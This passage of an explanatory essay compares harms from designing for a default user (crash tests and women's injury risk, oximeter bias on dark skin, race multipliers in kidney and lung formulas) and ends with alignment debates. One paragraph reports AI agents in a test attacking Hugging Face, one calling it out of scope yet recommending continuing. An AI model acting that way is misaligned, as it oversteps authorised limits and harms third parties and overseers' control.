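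Craig and colleagues also had to correct a version of their analysis published in 2023. Its models for each part of the body left out everyone with no injury there, and compared people with moderate injuries only with people with minor ones. The results were fairly evenly split between the sexes. When the team included the uninjured, nearly all the estimates shifted towards higher risk for women.

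### Two people in one car

Comparing a woman and a man in the same car rules out differences in the cars they drive as an explanation. Filzwieser (2026), in *Car Safety*, describes a Graz University of Technology study of Austrian crashes from 2012 to 2024. Corina Klug, whose team simulated the female and male bodies, coordinated the study. When a woman and a man were in the car together, her risk of injury was 1.6 times his. At lower collision speeds, her risk of serious injury or death was more than twice his. The gap was clearest among people over 50.

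Two people in the same car share its weight, its speed and whatever hit it, but they sit in different seats. Women ride as passengers more often than men do, and the Graz team found that where and how someone sits on the passenger side has a large effect on injury for both sexes. Klug notes that engineers do not design belts and airbags for a seat pushed far back or reclined. A simple comparison of men and women in the same car may therefore reflect differences in seating as well as in their bodies.

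Double pair comparison removes the effect of the seat. Suppose that, in crashes with a man in the front passenger seat, 110 drivers die for every 100 passengers when a woman is driving, and 100 drivers die for every 100 passengers when a man is driving (invented figures). The male passengers' deaths indicate how severe the crashes were, so dividing the first ratio by the second shows that a woman driver is 1.1 times as likely to die as a man driver in a similar crash, or 10% more likely. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) applied this method to US deaths from 1975 to 2020, matching people on seat, vehicle type, airbag, belt and age. Women from their twenties to their forties were about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age.

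For deaths in frontal crashes, however, Craig and colleagues estimate lower odds for women than for men, though the difference is not significant. The gap is larger in their raw totals, in which 0.44% of men and 0.24% of women died. Men's crashes tend to be worse. In the driver sample of *BMI and Risk of Serious Upper Body Injury Following Motor Vehicle Crashes*, men had heavier vehicles but also a higher delta-v, more alcohol use, more rollovers and lower seat belt use. Adjusting for these differences moved women's odds of death from about half of men's to 0.82 times men's. If the records understate how severe men's crashes are, a full adjustment would raise women's relative odds further.

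Craig and colleagues tested this by keeping only vehicles with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom had died. For all non-rollover crashes, the odds ratio for death rose from just under 0.9 to 1.12, close to the 13.5% excess in an NHTSA study that used paired occupants. Neither of their odds ratios was statistically significant, but the direction of the difference depended on which crashes they included.

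| Study | People compared | Main things held constant | Women relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forman and colleagues | belted, front seats, frontal crashes | delta-v, age, height, BMI, model year | odds of serious injury 1.73 |
| Brumbelow and Jermakian | belted drivers, compatible frontal crashes | also size match, airbag, safety rating | odds of moderate injury 2.23; serious, excluding arms and legs, 0.98 |
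| Craig and colleagues | everyone aged 13 or over, frontal crashes | about twenty factors, with gaps filled in | odds of moderate injury 1.46; serious 1.16 |
| Filzwieser | woman and man in the same car | car and crash | risk of any injury 1.6 |
| Abrams and Bass | pairs of occupants in fatal crashes | crash, seat, belt, airbag, age | risk of death about 1.2 in their 20s to 40s |

### Is a smaller car part of the harm?

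IIHS treats the type of car as a confounder that hides the true effect of sex. Whether it should be treated that way depends on the purpose. A better dummy can help only with differences that arise when a woman and a man have the same crash in the same car, so a regulator deciding whether to pay for one should remove the effect of the car. A health ministry counting broken legs should keep that effect, because a woman's leg broken when a pickup hits her small car still belongs in the count. Jermakian accepts that the mismatch between small cars and pickups is a real harm and argues for other remedies, such as automatic braking, which many heavy pickups still lacked in 2022, and technology that warns speeding drivers or stops them from speeding.

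The class of vehicle alone cannot come close to explaining a doubling of risk, even if cars are twice as dangerous as pickups. If 10% of people who crash in cars were hurt, 7% in SUVs and minivans and 5% in pickups, whatever their sex (invented figures), then with roughly the mix of vehicles that IIHS reports, 9.0% of women and 8.4% of men would be hurt. Women's risk would be only 7% higher. Differences in weight within a class, and in who strikes whom, would have to explain most of the doubling. Brumbelow and Jermakian's restriction changed all of these together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

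Some of the other adjustments have the same problem. Craig and colleagues control for whether the crash trapped a person in the vehicle, but women are trapped more often than men, according to research cited in *Sex-related disparities in vehicle crash injury and hemodynamics*. If being trapped makes injuries worse, controlling for it removes some of the harm the analysis was meant to measure.

Forman and colleagues and Craig and colleagues both adjust for height, in effect comparing a tall woman with a short man. Most short people are women, so if cars tuned for a man of 175 cm protect short people badly, the adjustment attributes a harm that falls mostly on women to height instead of sex. This probably changed little in the NHTSA models, since height had no significant link with 86% of the injuries. But in NHTSA's review of individual deaths in frontal crashes with modern belts and airbags,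 personal factors such as age, height, belt use and seating position played a part for 32% of the women and 18% of the men.

Women's greater risk of leg and foot injury is the firmest finding, because it appears whichever crashes researchers select. The cause is unclear. Women's ankles may be weaker, their feet may meet the pedals differently, or the car may be tuned for a heavier body. Injury records would look much the same in each case. Jermakian doubts that putting the existing small female dummy in the driver's seat would reveal anything about these injuries that the male dummy doesn't, and says researchers first need to find out how the injuries happen.

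### Oximeter readings checked against blood

In December 2020, Sjoding and colleagues published the hospital study that brought oximeters back to public attention. They took paired SpO2 and SaO2 readings from the medical records of adults receiving oxygen. According to HealthDay (2021), one group had 1,333 white and 276 Black patients at the University of Michigan, with 10,789 pairs from the first seven months of 2020. A larger group from several hospitals had 7,342 white and 1,050 Black patients, with 37,308 pairs.

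Occult hypoxaemia here means an oximeter reading of 92–96% when the blood sample showed oxygen saturation below 88%. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) reports that, among Michigan readings in the 92–96% range, this occurred in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. In the larger group, the figures were 17% and 6%.

These percentages are shares of the reassuring readings, not of the patients with low oxygen. Suppose a ward takes 1,000 readings, 100 of them from patients with low oxygen. The oximeter shows 92–96% for 30 of those 100, and for 400 readings in all. It has missed 30% of the low cases, but only 7.5% of its reassuring readings are wrong. On a second ward with the same oximeter but half as many patients with low oxygen, about 4% of the reassuring readings are wrong. A group of sicker patients will therefore have a higher rate on Sjoding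 and colleagues' measure even if the device is equally accurate for everyone. This could account for part of the threefold gap, especially in a Covid year.

Medical records have other weaknesses. Staff draw arterial blood from patients they are worried about, so the paired oximeter and blood readings do not represent everyone on the ward. Race is a rough guide to skin tone. The records also do not always show that the two measurements were taken at the same moment, which matters when a patient's oxygen is changing quickly.

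The finding has held up in other hospitals. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of more than 26,000 intensive-care and surgical patients at three US academic centres, with over 128,000 paired readings. The study used a wider definition of occult hypoxaemia, which allowed any SpO2 of 92% or more. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients were still significantly more likely to have the condition. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) examined patients outside intensive care in US veterans' hospitals.

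It is harder to establish whether missing low oxygen harms patients. Doctors use oximeter readings to decide who needs urgent attention and how much oxygen to give, so an overestimate can delay both. Hospital records are consistent with this. Patients with hidden low oxygen had organ failure scores similar to other patients' when their blood was first sampled, but they later developed more organ dysfunction, and more of them died in hospital. Faulty readings may explain the difference, but so may poor circulation, which makes oximeters misread and is also a sign that a patient is about to get worse. In that case, a perfect oximeter would save fewer patients than the raw difference in deaths suggests. The similar starting scores make this second explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because they are only a coarse measure of illness.

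### Five home oximeters in intensive care

Martin and colleagues designed the EXAKT study to avoid most of the problems with medical records. It tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service in England had lent to Covid patients at home during the pandemic. Between June 2022 and August 2024, staff in 24 intensive care units put two of the models on one of a patient's hands just before a routine arterial blood sample. The 903 patients provided 5,656 blood samples, which gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. Researchers measured skin tone on the back of the hand with a colour meter, and deliberately recruited more people with dark skin than a random sample would have included.

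At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light, depending on the oximeter model. Martin and colleagues then counted missed cases using the cut-offs given to home patients, who were told to seek medical help at 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. For the first cut-off, a miss was a reading above 94% when true saturation was 92% or less, so the guidance would not have prompted the patient to seek help. Across the five models, the miss rate ranged from 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin and from 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin.

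The device mattered as much as the skin. The highest miss rate for light skin, 26.9%, was more than three times the lowest for dark skin, 7.6%. Models that missed few cases read low on everybody, which caused more false alarms. People with dark skin had fewer false alarms than people with light skin on every model, and Martin and colleagues reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. However, the readings also tended to separate patients with low oxygen from the others less well as skin got darker, which a different cut-off could not fix.

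Neither the average error nor ARMS reflected the gap in missed cases, partly because ARMS mostly measured random scatter, which was large. The other reason is that all five models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, and most readings were taken when it was high. In the table, a device with this pattern reads one point higher for dark skin. The table's errors are invented, but the 16% share of low readings comes from EXAKT.

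| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Error when oxygen is high (84% of readings) | −2 | −1 |
| Error when oxygen is low (16% of readings) | +1 | +2 |
| Average error | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| ARMS, with random scatter of 3 points | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The device performs better on dark skin by both summary measures, but worse at the low saturations where a wrong reading is dangerous.

Only 95 of EXAKT's blood samples had an oxygen saturation below 88%, so its estimates of occult hypoxaemia are imprecise. Very ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can increase the effect of skin tone, and most people who used these oximeters at home were less ill. The study did not test the more expensive models that hospitals use. Martin and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of about 400 patients each, both of which judged skin tone subjectively. One found a larger bias on darker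 skin and the other found no effect.

### Counting breathing pauses

Sleep clinics use oximeters to help diagnose sleep apnoea, in which a person's breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night. Under one common rule, an episode counts only if blood oxygen falls by at least 4 points. In a study of 1,955 older Americans covered by Healio (2023), Azarbarzin's group reported that Black people had lower "desaturation sensitivity" on a finger oximeter. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes the fuller version, published in November. Among episodes identified from airflow, the share that met the 4-point rule was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one long-running study and 20% lower in another. Fewer counted episodes can mean a milder diagnosis, and a patient whose count is too low may not get treatment.

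The rule depends on the change in the reading, so an oximeter that always read two points high would not affect the result. The device has to understate the fall. Melanin could cause this by weakening the response to changing oxygen, as it did in the experiment on pigs, but the effect must be fairly strong. With the 3% loss in the earlier textbook illustration, a true fall of 5 points would show as 4.85 and still count, and only falls between 4 and about 4.1 points would be missed. A 20% shortfall needs a larger loss, or a great many episodes just above the 4-point threshold.

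No one drew arterial blood from these sleepers, so Azarbarzin and colleagues checked the oximeter results by scoring the same episodes by heart-rate response, which doesn't require shining light through the skin. They found no comparable racial gap. The heart-rate score was also linked to heart disease or death among Black participants in both studies, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly linked. These results make the oximeter a likely cause of the gap, but they don't rule out a real difference in the body, because a pause in breathing could disturb two people's hearts equally and lower one person's oxygen less. Azarbarzin wants better measurements and does not propose separate diagnostic cut-offs by race.

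### What can settle each comparison

EXAKT checked each oximeter reading against a blood sample from the same patient, so it didn't need to match patients by age or illness. That kind of comparison is impossible after a crash, because when a woman breaks her ankle, nobody can observe what would have happened to an average man in her seat. The Graz team came nearest by reconstructing real crashes on a computer with virtual bodies of both sexes, but its results depend on how well the model represents bone and muscle.

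For this reason, statistical adjustment has a different effect in the two cases. A better measure of skin tone gives a more precise answer to the same question, while adding car weight or driver height to an injury model changes what the number means. Two careful teams can therefore report 0.98 and 1.73 without either having made a mistake.

The oximeter's advantage covers only the error in the reading. Hospital records are no more decisive than crash records about whether that error killed a patient, because the answer depends on what would have happened with an accurate reading. But regulators can act on the error alone. The FDA's draft sets a limit in percentage points on the gap between skin tones, and a laboratory can check it. A crash regulator who wanted a similar limit on the injury gap between women and men would first have to decide whether to count the part of the gap that comes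 from women driving lighter cars.

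## What happened when the assumed user was changed

It is hard to tell from injury and hospital records whether designing for a default user caused a harm, because people who differ in sex or skin tone differ in other ways too. A more direct test is to change the assumed user and see what happens. Regulators and manufacturers have done this several times, though they usually changed other things in the same years.

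### Airbags for a man without a seat belt

In 1984, when the US government decided that cars must protect people automatically, only about 14% of drivers wore seat belts. It therefore required cars to protect an unbelted, mid-sized male dummy in a 30 mph (48 km/h) crash into a rigid barrier. This set both the size and the behaviour of the default user. The choice was reasonable at the time, and the government made it openly.

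The requirement largely determined how hard an airbag had to push. At 48 km/h, the 78 kg male dummy has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of about 6.9 kilojoules, and a 49 kg woman has about 4.4. Without a seat belt, the airbag, steering column and knee padding must absorb nearly all of that energy in the short space in front of the driver. The bag also has to fill within a few hundredths of a second, before the driver reaches it. Early airbags burst out of their covers at up to about 200 mph (320 km/h).

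The airbag endangered people who were close to it as it began to open: short drivers, unbelted children who slid forward when the driver braked, and babies in rear-facing child seats in the front, whose heads were a few inches from the airbag's cover. Many of the deaths happened in minor crashes that the victims would otherwise have survived.

NHTSA investigated the deaths one by one. Its May 2000 rule lists 158 confirmed deaths up to that April: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. The agency estimated that airbags had saved more than 5,000 people by then. Overall, airbags saved far more people than they killed, but they did more harm than good for young children in the front seat.

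In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers replace the unbelted barrier test with a gentler sled test. Most 1998 models had weaker airbags as a result. A 2000 rule brought back an unbelted barrier test at no more than 40 km/h, where the male dummy has 31% less kinetic energy than at 48 km/h. It also added the small female dummy to the barrier tests and required tests with dummies placed close to the airbag, representing a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman. For the children, carmakers could make the airbag inflate gently or have it switch off when a sensor detected a child. These requirements began to take effect in 2003.

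According to the IIHS, airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, and nearly 90% of them were in vehicles made before 1998. The older vehicles' extra years on the road can hardly explain so large a difference.

NHTSA had expected more unbelted adults to die with weaker airbags. But when Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency, evaluated the 1998–99 redesign in 2006, he found that it had reduced the risk to children and protected teenagers and adults about as well as before. The average man therefore doesn't seem to have lost much. The effect of the later, more advanced airbags is less clear. Braver, Shardell and Teoh (2010), in *How Have Changes in Air Bag Designs Affected Frontal Crash Mortality?*, found a higher death rate among belted drivers with these airbags than with the simpler weakened ones, and called for more research.

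The airbag deaths are the best evidence that designing for a default user killed people, because investigators could trace individual deaths to the bag. It is less clear what ended the deaths. From 1996, safety campaigns urged parents to put children in the back seat, more people wore belts, and some owners got permission to fit an airbag off switch. Carmakers also weakened the bags several years before the rules required the new dummies. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from relaxing the requirement to protect an unbelted man. The new tests made it harder for carmakers to go back to dangerous bags.

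### Women's extra risk in newer cars

*Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, NHTSA, 2022) estimated how much more likely a woman is than a man to die in a similar crash. It used data on 255,566 vehicles in US crashes between 1975 and 2019. Each vehicle had a driver and a front passenger, either both belted or both unbelted, and at least one of them died.

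They used double pair comparison, but predicted the deaths using only the two people's ages and sexes, with one equation for drivers and one for passengers. They applied the equations to one standard set of 131,067 vehicles, so a change in the ages of people who crash should not by itself create a trend.

Averaged over both seats, women's risk was 18.3% higher than men's in vehicles of model years 1960–2009 and 6.3% higher in those of 2010–2020. This 12-point fall has a margin of error of 5.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For model years 2015–2020 the estimate is 2.9%, but its margin is 9.8 points, so women's risk could be anywhere from 7% lower than men's to 13% higher. NHTSA quoted the 2.9% in a 2026 press release without the margin.

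The added dummy seems an obvious explanation for the fall, but the dates fit it badly.

| Model years | Women's extra risk of death | Changes in these years |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 21.6% | airbags spread |
| 1995–1999 | 13.6% | airbags for both front seats become standard; weaker bags from 1998 |
| 2000–2004 | 9.7% | small female dummy enters federal frontal tests in 2003 |
| 2005–2009 | 10.0% | carmakers finish adopting the advanced-airbag rule |
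| 2010–2014 | 8.0% | small female dummy enters the federal side test and all the star-rating tests |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% | |

The gap shrank most before the small female dummy entered the frontal tests, and it did not shrink while carmakers were adopting those tests. *Newer Cars Appear to Significantly Reduce Gender Disparities in Crash Outcomes*, NHTSA's press release for the study, dates the fall from model year 2000 and links it to stronger federal standards, which leaves out the eight-point drop of the late 1990s. The dummy may still have helped, because carmakers knew what the new rule would require before it took effect and may have redesigned some cars early. The last drop, from 8.0% to 2.9%, also came after the dummy was added to the star ratings, but the margin of error is too wide to confirm that the gap fell.

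Increased seat belt use accounts for some of the trend. Both occupants wore belts in 31% of the 1960–2009 vehicles and 83% of the 2010–2020 ones. In the older vehicles, women's extra risk was 15.6% with belts and 19.9% without. If only belt use had changed, the overall figure would have fallen from 18.3% to roughly 16%. The remaining drop of about ten points came from a smaller gap between women and men with the same belt use.

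Among belted people, women's extra risk was 21.0% in vehicles with no airbags, 9.7% in vehicles with airbags for both front seats, and 5.8% in vehicles that also had pretensioners and load limiters. Load limiters plausibly caused part of the improvement. They cap the force on the chest, which should help people with weaker ribs most, and an older or smaller person's ribs may break at a lower force than an average man's. But newer vehicles also have stronger cabins and better sensors, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from those of the belts and airbags.

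Frontal dummies have little effect on rollover safety, so rollovers are a useful check. In vehicles with airbags, women's extra risk in rollovers was 23.3% when neither occupant wore a belt and 3.5% when both did, so the gap can shrink a great deal without a female dummy.

In crashes that hit the side of the car next to the occupant, however, women's extra risk has barely shrunk. It was 22.6% for belted people in cars with no side airbags and 19.9% in cars with airbags for the head and torso. The IIHS began using a small female dummy in its side test in 2003, and the federal side test followed in 2010. These figures show that adding such a dummy doesn't guarantee a much smaller gap, but they don't show that it was useless, because many of the cars with side airbags may be older than the federal change.

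The gap between women's and men's risk also differs by seat, but it is not consistently smaller in the passenger seat, where the small female dummy sits in the frontal test for the US star ratings. Over all types of crash, women's risk in pickups, SUVs and vans with the newest belts was 7.6% lower than men's in the driver's seat and 18.1% higher in the passenger seat, though both margins of error exceed ten points. In ordinary cars, the gap was slightly smaller in the passenger seat, at 5.0% against 7.2% for drivers.

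Under the 1984 rule, carmakers could install automatic seat belts instead of airbags, but the gap in risk between women and men was about twice as wide with the automatic belts. Women's extra risk was 31.1% in cars with a lap belt and an automatic shoulder belt, compared with 15.7% for belted people in cars with airbags but without pretensioners or load limiters. It was 19.9% with ordinary three-point belts in cars without airbags. Noh and colleagues don't explain why the gap was wider with automatic belts. The belt may have crossed a smaller body in the wrong place, or people may have worn it differently.

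Part of the gap also seems to have nothing to do with car design. Evans's *Female compared with male fatality risk from similar physical impacts* sorted 245,836 traffic deaths into 14 categories of vehicle, seat, and belt or helmet use. The pattern was similar in all of them, and women aged about 20 to 35 were 28% more likely to die than men. Some of the categories were for motorcycles, which have no seat belts for engineers to tune to a male dummy, so a bodily difference would explain the pattern well. However, the gap is much smaller in modern vehicles, which shows that a bodily difference does not have to produce a fixed difference in deaths. Better restraints can compensate for it, whichever sex's body prompted engineers to improve them.

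Noh and colleagues measured only women's risk relative to men's. That gap could close because men became less safe, so the result is worth checking against separate figures for each sex.

### Volvo's own crash records

Volvo has collected data on crashes of its cars in Sweden since 1970. *Designing for Equal Occupant Protection*, by Jakobsson and Broberg, who both work for Volvo, uses these data to compare injuries across five decades of models. An insurer tells Volvo about any crash whose repair cost exceeds a threshold, and the company sends the owner a questionnaire. With permission, a physician on its team grades any injuries from medical records. The table shows the share of belted drivers who had at least a moderate injury.

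| Model years | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| 1980–1989 | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| 1990–1999 | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 2000–2009 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 2010–2019 | 2.0% | 2.1% |

Risk fell sharply for both sexes, and women's went from about a third higher than men's in the 1970s cars to nearly equal in the 2010s ones. But the 2010s group includes only about 34 injured women and 83 injured men, so women's true risk could be anywhere from roughly 30% lower than men's to 55% higher.

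Business Motoring's *Crash protection for women improving faster than overall average, Volvo finds* repeats Volvo's claim that women's risk fell by 88%. That figure is in the paper, but it seems to be a misprint, because a fall from 12.3% to 2.1% is a reduction of 83%, and 88% is the upper limit of the paper's confidence interval (75% to 88%).

The summary of *Cars are more dangerous for women than men* (Jervis, 2026) suggests that female passengers get equal protection only in a Volvo. Jakobsson and Broberg's study cannot support this because it includes no other make, and they warn against generalising from one brand in one country. The American data suggest that the gap has narrowed across the industry, so the equality Volvo found may not be unique to Volvo.

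The records have other limits. Only about 30% of owners now return the questionnaire, and frontal crashes have become slightly less severe. Modern cars have expensive sensors that can push a mild crash over the repair threshold, which would make newer cars look safer. These problems affect the long-term fall more than the comparison between women and men, unless women and men differ in which crashes they report.

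Volvo credits its method of starting from injuries in real crashes, rather than from the official tests, and working back to their causes. In 1994, for example, it put its side airbag in the seat instead of the door so that the bag would be well placed for people of more sizes and in more seating positions. It also improved the back seat when no law or rating required it, and passengers there were about as safe as those in front. Injury rates in collisions with large animals, mostly moose, fell from 7.0% to 0.7%, although no standard test covers these collisions.

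This is decent evidence that a company can protect people the official tests don't represent by looking at who is being hurt. It is weaker evidence that this method produced the equality between women and men. Volvo's cars also passed the same tests as other companies' cars, and Jakobsson and Broberg did not try to measure how much those tests contributed.

Surprisingly, women and men in Volvo's data on frontal crashes had moderate or worse leg injuries at almost the same rate, 3.6% and 3.5%, even in 1980s models. American researchers have found a clearly higher rate among women. Volvos vary little in size, so the women and men in this sample were driving similar cars, which may explain some of the disagreement. But a large gap remained in the American data when IIHS researchers compared only compatible crashes, so differences in how each country samples crashes may also matter.

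### Formulas that named a group

Leaving the user unspecified can be a mistake, but doctors have also made the opposite one by using a patient's group in a formula when they should have measured something about the patient.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove. High creatinine suggests slow filtering, but muscular people also produce more creatinine. The CKD-EPI formula, published in 2009, estimated GFR from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

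The multiplier came from studies in which Black participants had, on average, a higher measured GFR than other participants with the same creatinine. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the formula did not include a measurement of muscle, so it gave a thin Black patient and a muscular one the same adjustment.

In the US, a patient can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20. If the formula gave 18 before the race adjustment, a Black patient's final result was 18 × 1.159, or 20.9. A white patient with the same blood test could start accumulating time at once, while the Black patient had to wait until their kidneys got worse.

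Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared the old formula with replacements on people whose GFR had been measured directly, in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The table shows the median error in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface area. A plus sign means the formula made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
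|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The old formula overestimated kidney function in Black patients, so its multiplier for them was too large on average. Deleting the multiplier produced a larger underestimate. Refitting the formula without race divided the error between Black and non-Black patients, much as recalibrating the imaginary oximeter on equal numbers of light- and dark-skinned people did in the earlier example.

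The better solution was to measure cystatin C, a protein that nearly all cells produce. Its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. A formula that used both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate than one using either alone, and the difference between Black and other participants was smaller. The cystatin C test costs more than the creatinine test, and fewer laboratories offer it.

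US transplant authorities also corrected waiting times retroactively. By March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of about two years of credit, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, as reported by the Associated Press. That is the number of people the multiplier had delayed, not the number who died or became sicker as a result. A lower estimate of kidney function also has drawbacks, since it can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a useful drug or rule someone out as a living kidney donor.

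Lung tests had a similar adjustment. A patient blows into a spirometer, and software compares the volume with what a healthy person of the same age, height and sex would manage. Many devices lowered the expected volume by 10–15% for Black patients. Suppose a Black man's expected volume is 4.0 litres before adjustment and he blows 2.9 litres, or 73%. A 15% adjustment lowers the expected volume to 3.4 litres and raises his result to 85%. With a cut-off of 80%, the adjustment turns an abnormal result into a normal one.

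The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published equations without race in 2022, and the American Thoracic Society recommended them the next year. *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) estimated the effect in the US. The number of Black people classed as having one type of impairment, in which the lungs are small but the airways are not blocked, would rise by 141%, and the number of white people classed as having it would fall by 69%. Disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

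The old and new equations predicted illness and death about equally well, so accuracy gave no clear reason to prefer either. The effect on individuals depends on the decision the results are used for. Under the new equations, a Black veteran may gain a pension, but a Black firefighter may fail a medical examination, and a Black patient with lung cancer may seem too unwell for an operation. An average expectation is also based on a default user, because the formula leaves out poverty, pollution and body proportions, which all affect lung size.

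### Group labels and measured properties

Oximeter makers were wrong to ignore skin tone, but kidney specialists were wrong to include race, because the group label served a different purpose in each case.

Recruiting people from several groups helps testers find errors they would otherwise miss. But adjusting one person's result by group treats everyone in the group as having the average error. Suppose an oximeter reads 2 points too high on average for Black patients, but between 0 and 4 points too high depending on how dark their skin is (invented figures). Subtracting 2 from all their readings would leave some 2 points too high and others 2 points too low. Correcting by measured skin tone would avoid this. A hospital can still find out that something is wrong by comparing its records by race.

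Sex is a similarly coarse label in car crashes. Noh and colleagues found that women's extra risk was usually highest between the ages of 16 and 24 and shrank with age. For some types of car and restraint, women over 65 were less likely to die than men of the same age. A 2013 NHTSA report had likewise concluded that young women are more fragile than young men but that older women are less frail than older men. A restraint designed on the assumption that women are always more fragile than men would therefore be wrong for many older people.

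Cars already measure some of the properties that matter, so some safety systems can adjust to an occupant without identifying the person's sex. Many passenger seats weigh the occupant so that the airbag switches off for a small child and stays on for a small woman. Since about 2008, Volvo's back seats have had load limiters that adjust to the occupant's weight and the severity of the crash.

A measurement helps only if it captures what causes the harm. A seat sensor that measures weight can't detect how strong someone's ribs are, and a light teenager may fall between the child and the small woman it was designed to distinguish. Even height had no significant link with most of the injuries in NHTSA's 150 models. The distance between the breastbone and the airbag matters directly, and engineers can measure it or, as Volvo did with its side airbag, choose a design that depends on it less. Cars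 can't yet measure bone density, so age and sex remain useful clues to it, and engineers who want to protect people with weaker bones still have to test with bodies that represent them.

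## What these cases predict for AI alignment

AI developers also have to decide whose needs to test for, but researchers disagree about whether that decision is part of the engineering. Some think that choosing an AI system's target is a moral or political question, while reaching it is a technical one that involves no values. Others think that every target is incomplete, so the people doing the technical work fill the gaps with their own assumptions.

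### The argument that reaching a target is neutral

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a "simple thesis" that researchers can solve the technical problem now and add whatever values they like later. Gabriel doubts the thesis, but there are good reasons to take it seriously.

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a program with practically unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the definition doesn't depend on anybody's culture or income. Yet writing the program is still an unsolved problem. One obstacle is that designers must connect the goal to the program's model of the physical world without knowing in advance what that model will look like. Disagreement about human values therefore can't be the only difficulty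 in alignment.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. On this definition, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned but mistaken. Christiano expects that learning what people want will need quite different techniques from making a system try to do it, and thinks much of that learning is less urgent.

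People can also recognise some failures without debating values or knowing which users the developer had in mind. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test. One agent's output described the attack as outside the intended scope, then recommended continuing because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing it.

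Part of the dispute is about the word "alignment". AOI's *The problem with the word alignment* objects that speaking of a single "Alignment Problem" conflates several technical and social problems. Christiano's definition separates them, but he admits that working out the meaning of "what the operator wants" is also part of the technical problem. His definition also refers to only one operator. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that most technical discussion assumes one person and one agent. The neutral view is strongest in that case, because the person can correct the agent and nobody has to combine conflicting wishes.

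### The argument that somebody completes the target

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare training an AI system with writing a contract. A developer using reinforcement learning writes a reward function, which scores each action the system might take in each situation. An ideal contract would specify what each side owes in every situation, but economists have long known that nobody can write one. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" looks complete but doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

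People leave gaps in contracts because they fail to foresee a situation, because covering it would cost too much, or because no court could check whether it had happened. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and expect someone better informed to fill it later. Most of these reasons have counterparts in the engineering cases. A dummy of average female size was dropped for lack of funding, and the FDA left "darkly pigmented" for laboratories to interpret. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mismatches between a reward function and what people want are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

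Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill those gaps in similar ways. Suppose a mover is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The mover walks around it, though the contract doesn't mention vases, knowing that a court, an employer or the neighbours would blame anyone who knocked it over. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would have no such reason to avoid the vase.

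Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out, as the mover does, what the surrounding community would punish, rather than systems with one community's norms built in. This puts them closer to the neutral side than they first seem. They accept that every target is incomplete and look for a general skill that could complete it anywhere. They write that the parties to a contract can expect the process that fills its gaps to be neutral. That expectation is fair when the mover and the owner live in the same town and answer to the same courts, but a chatbot's users may live in a hundred countries, and somebody has to decide which community's reaction the system should predict. They describe this difficulty themselves, with a case in which the vase is sacred and the boxes hold urgent medical equipment.

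A complete contract for a chatbot would need the right score for every possible answer to every possible prompt, according to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), and no developer can supply all those scores.

Gabriel adds that the technical method may favour some values. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise total reward over time, which resembles utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. It is less clear how to use it to respect rights, which gains to other people do not override. Gabriel also argues that researchers who hope to avoid choosing values by having the system learn them from human behaviour must still decide whose behaviour to use, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel.

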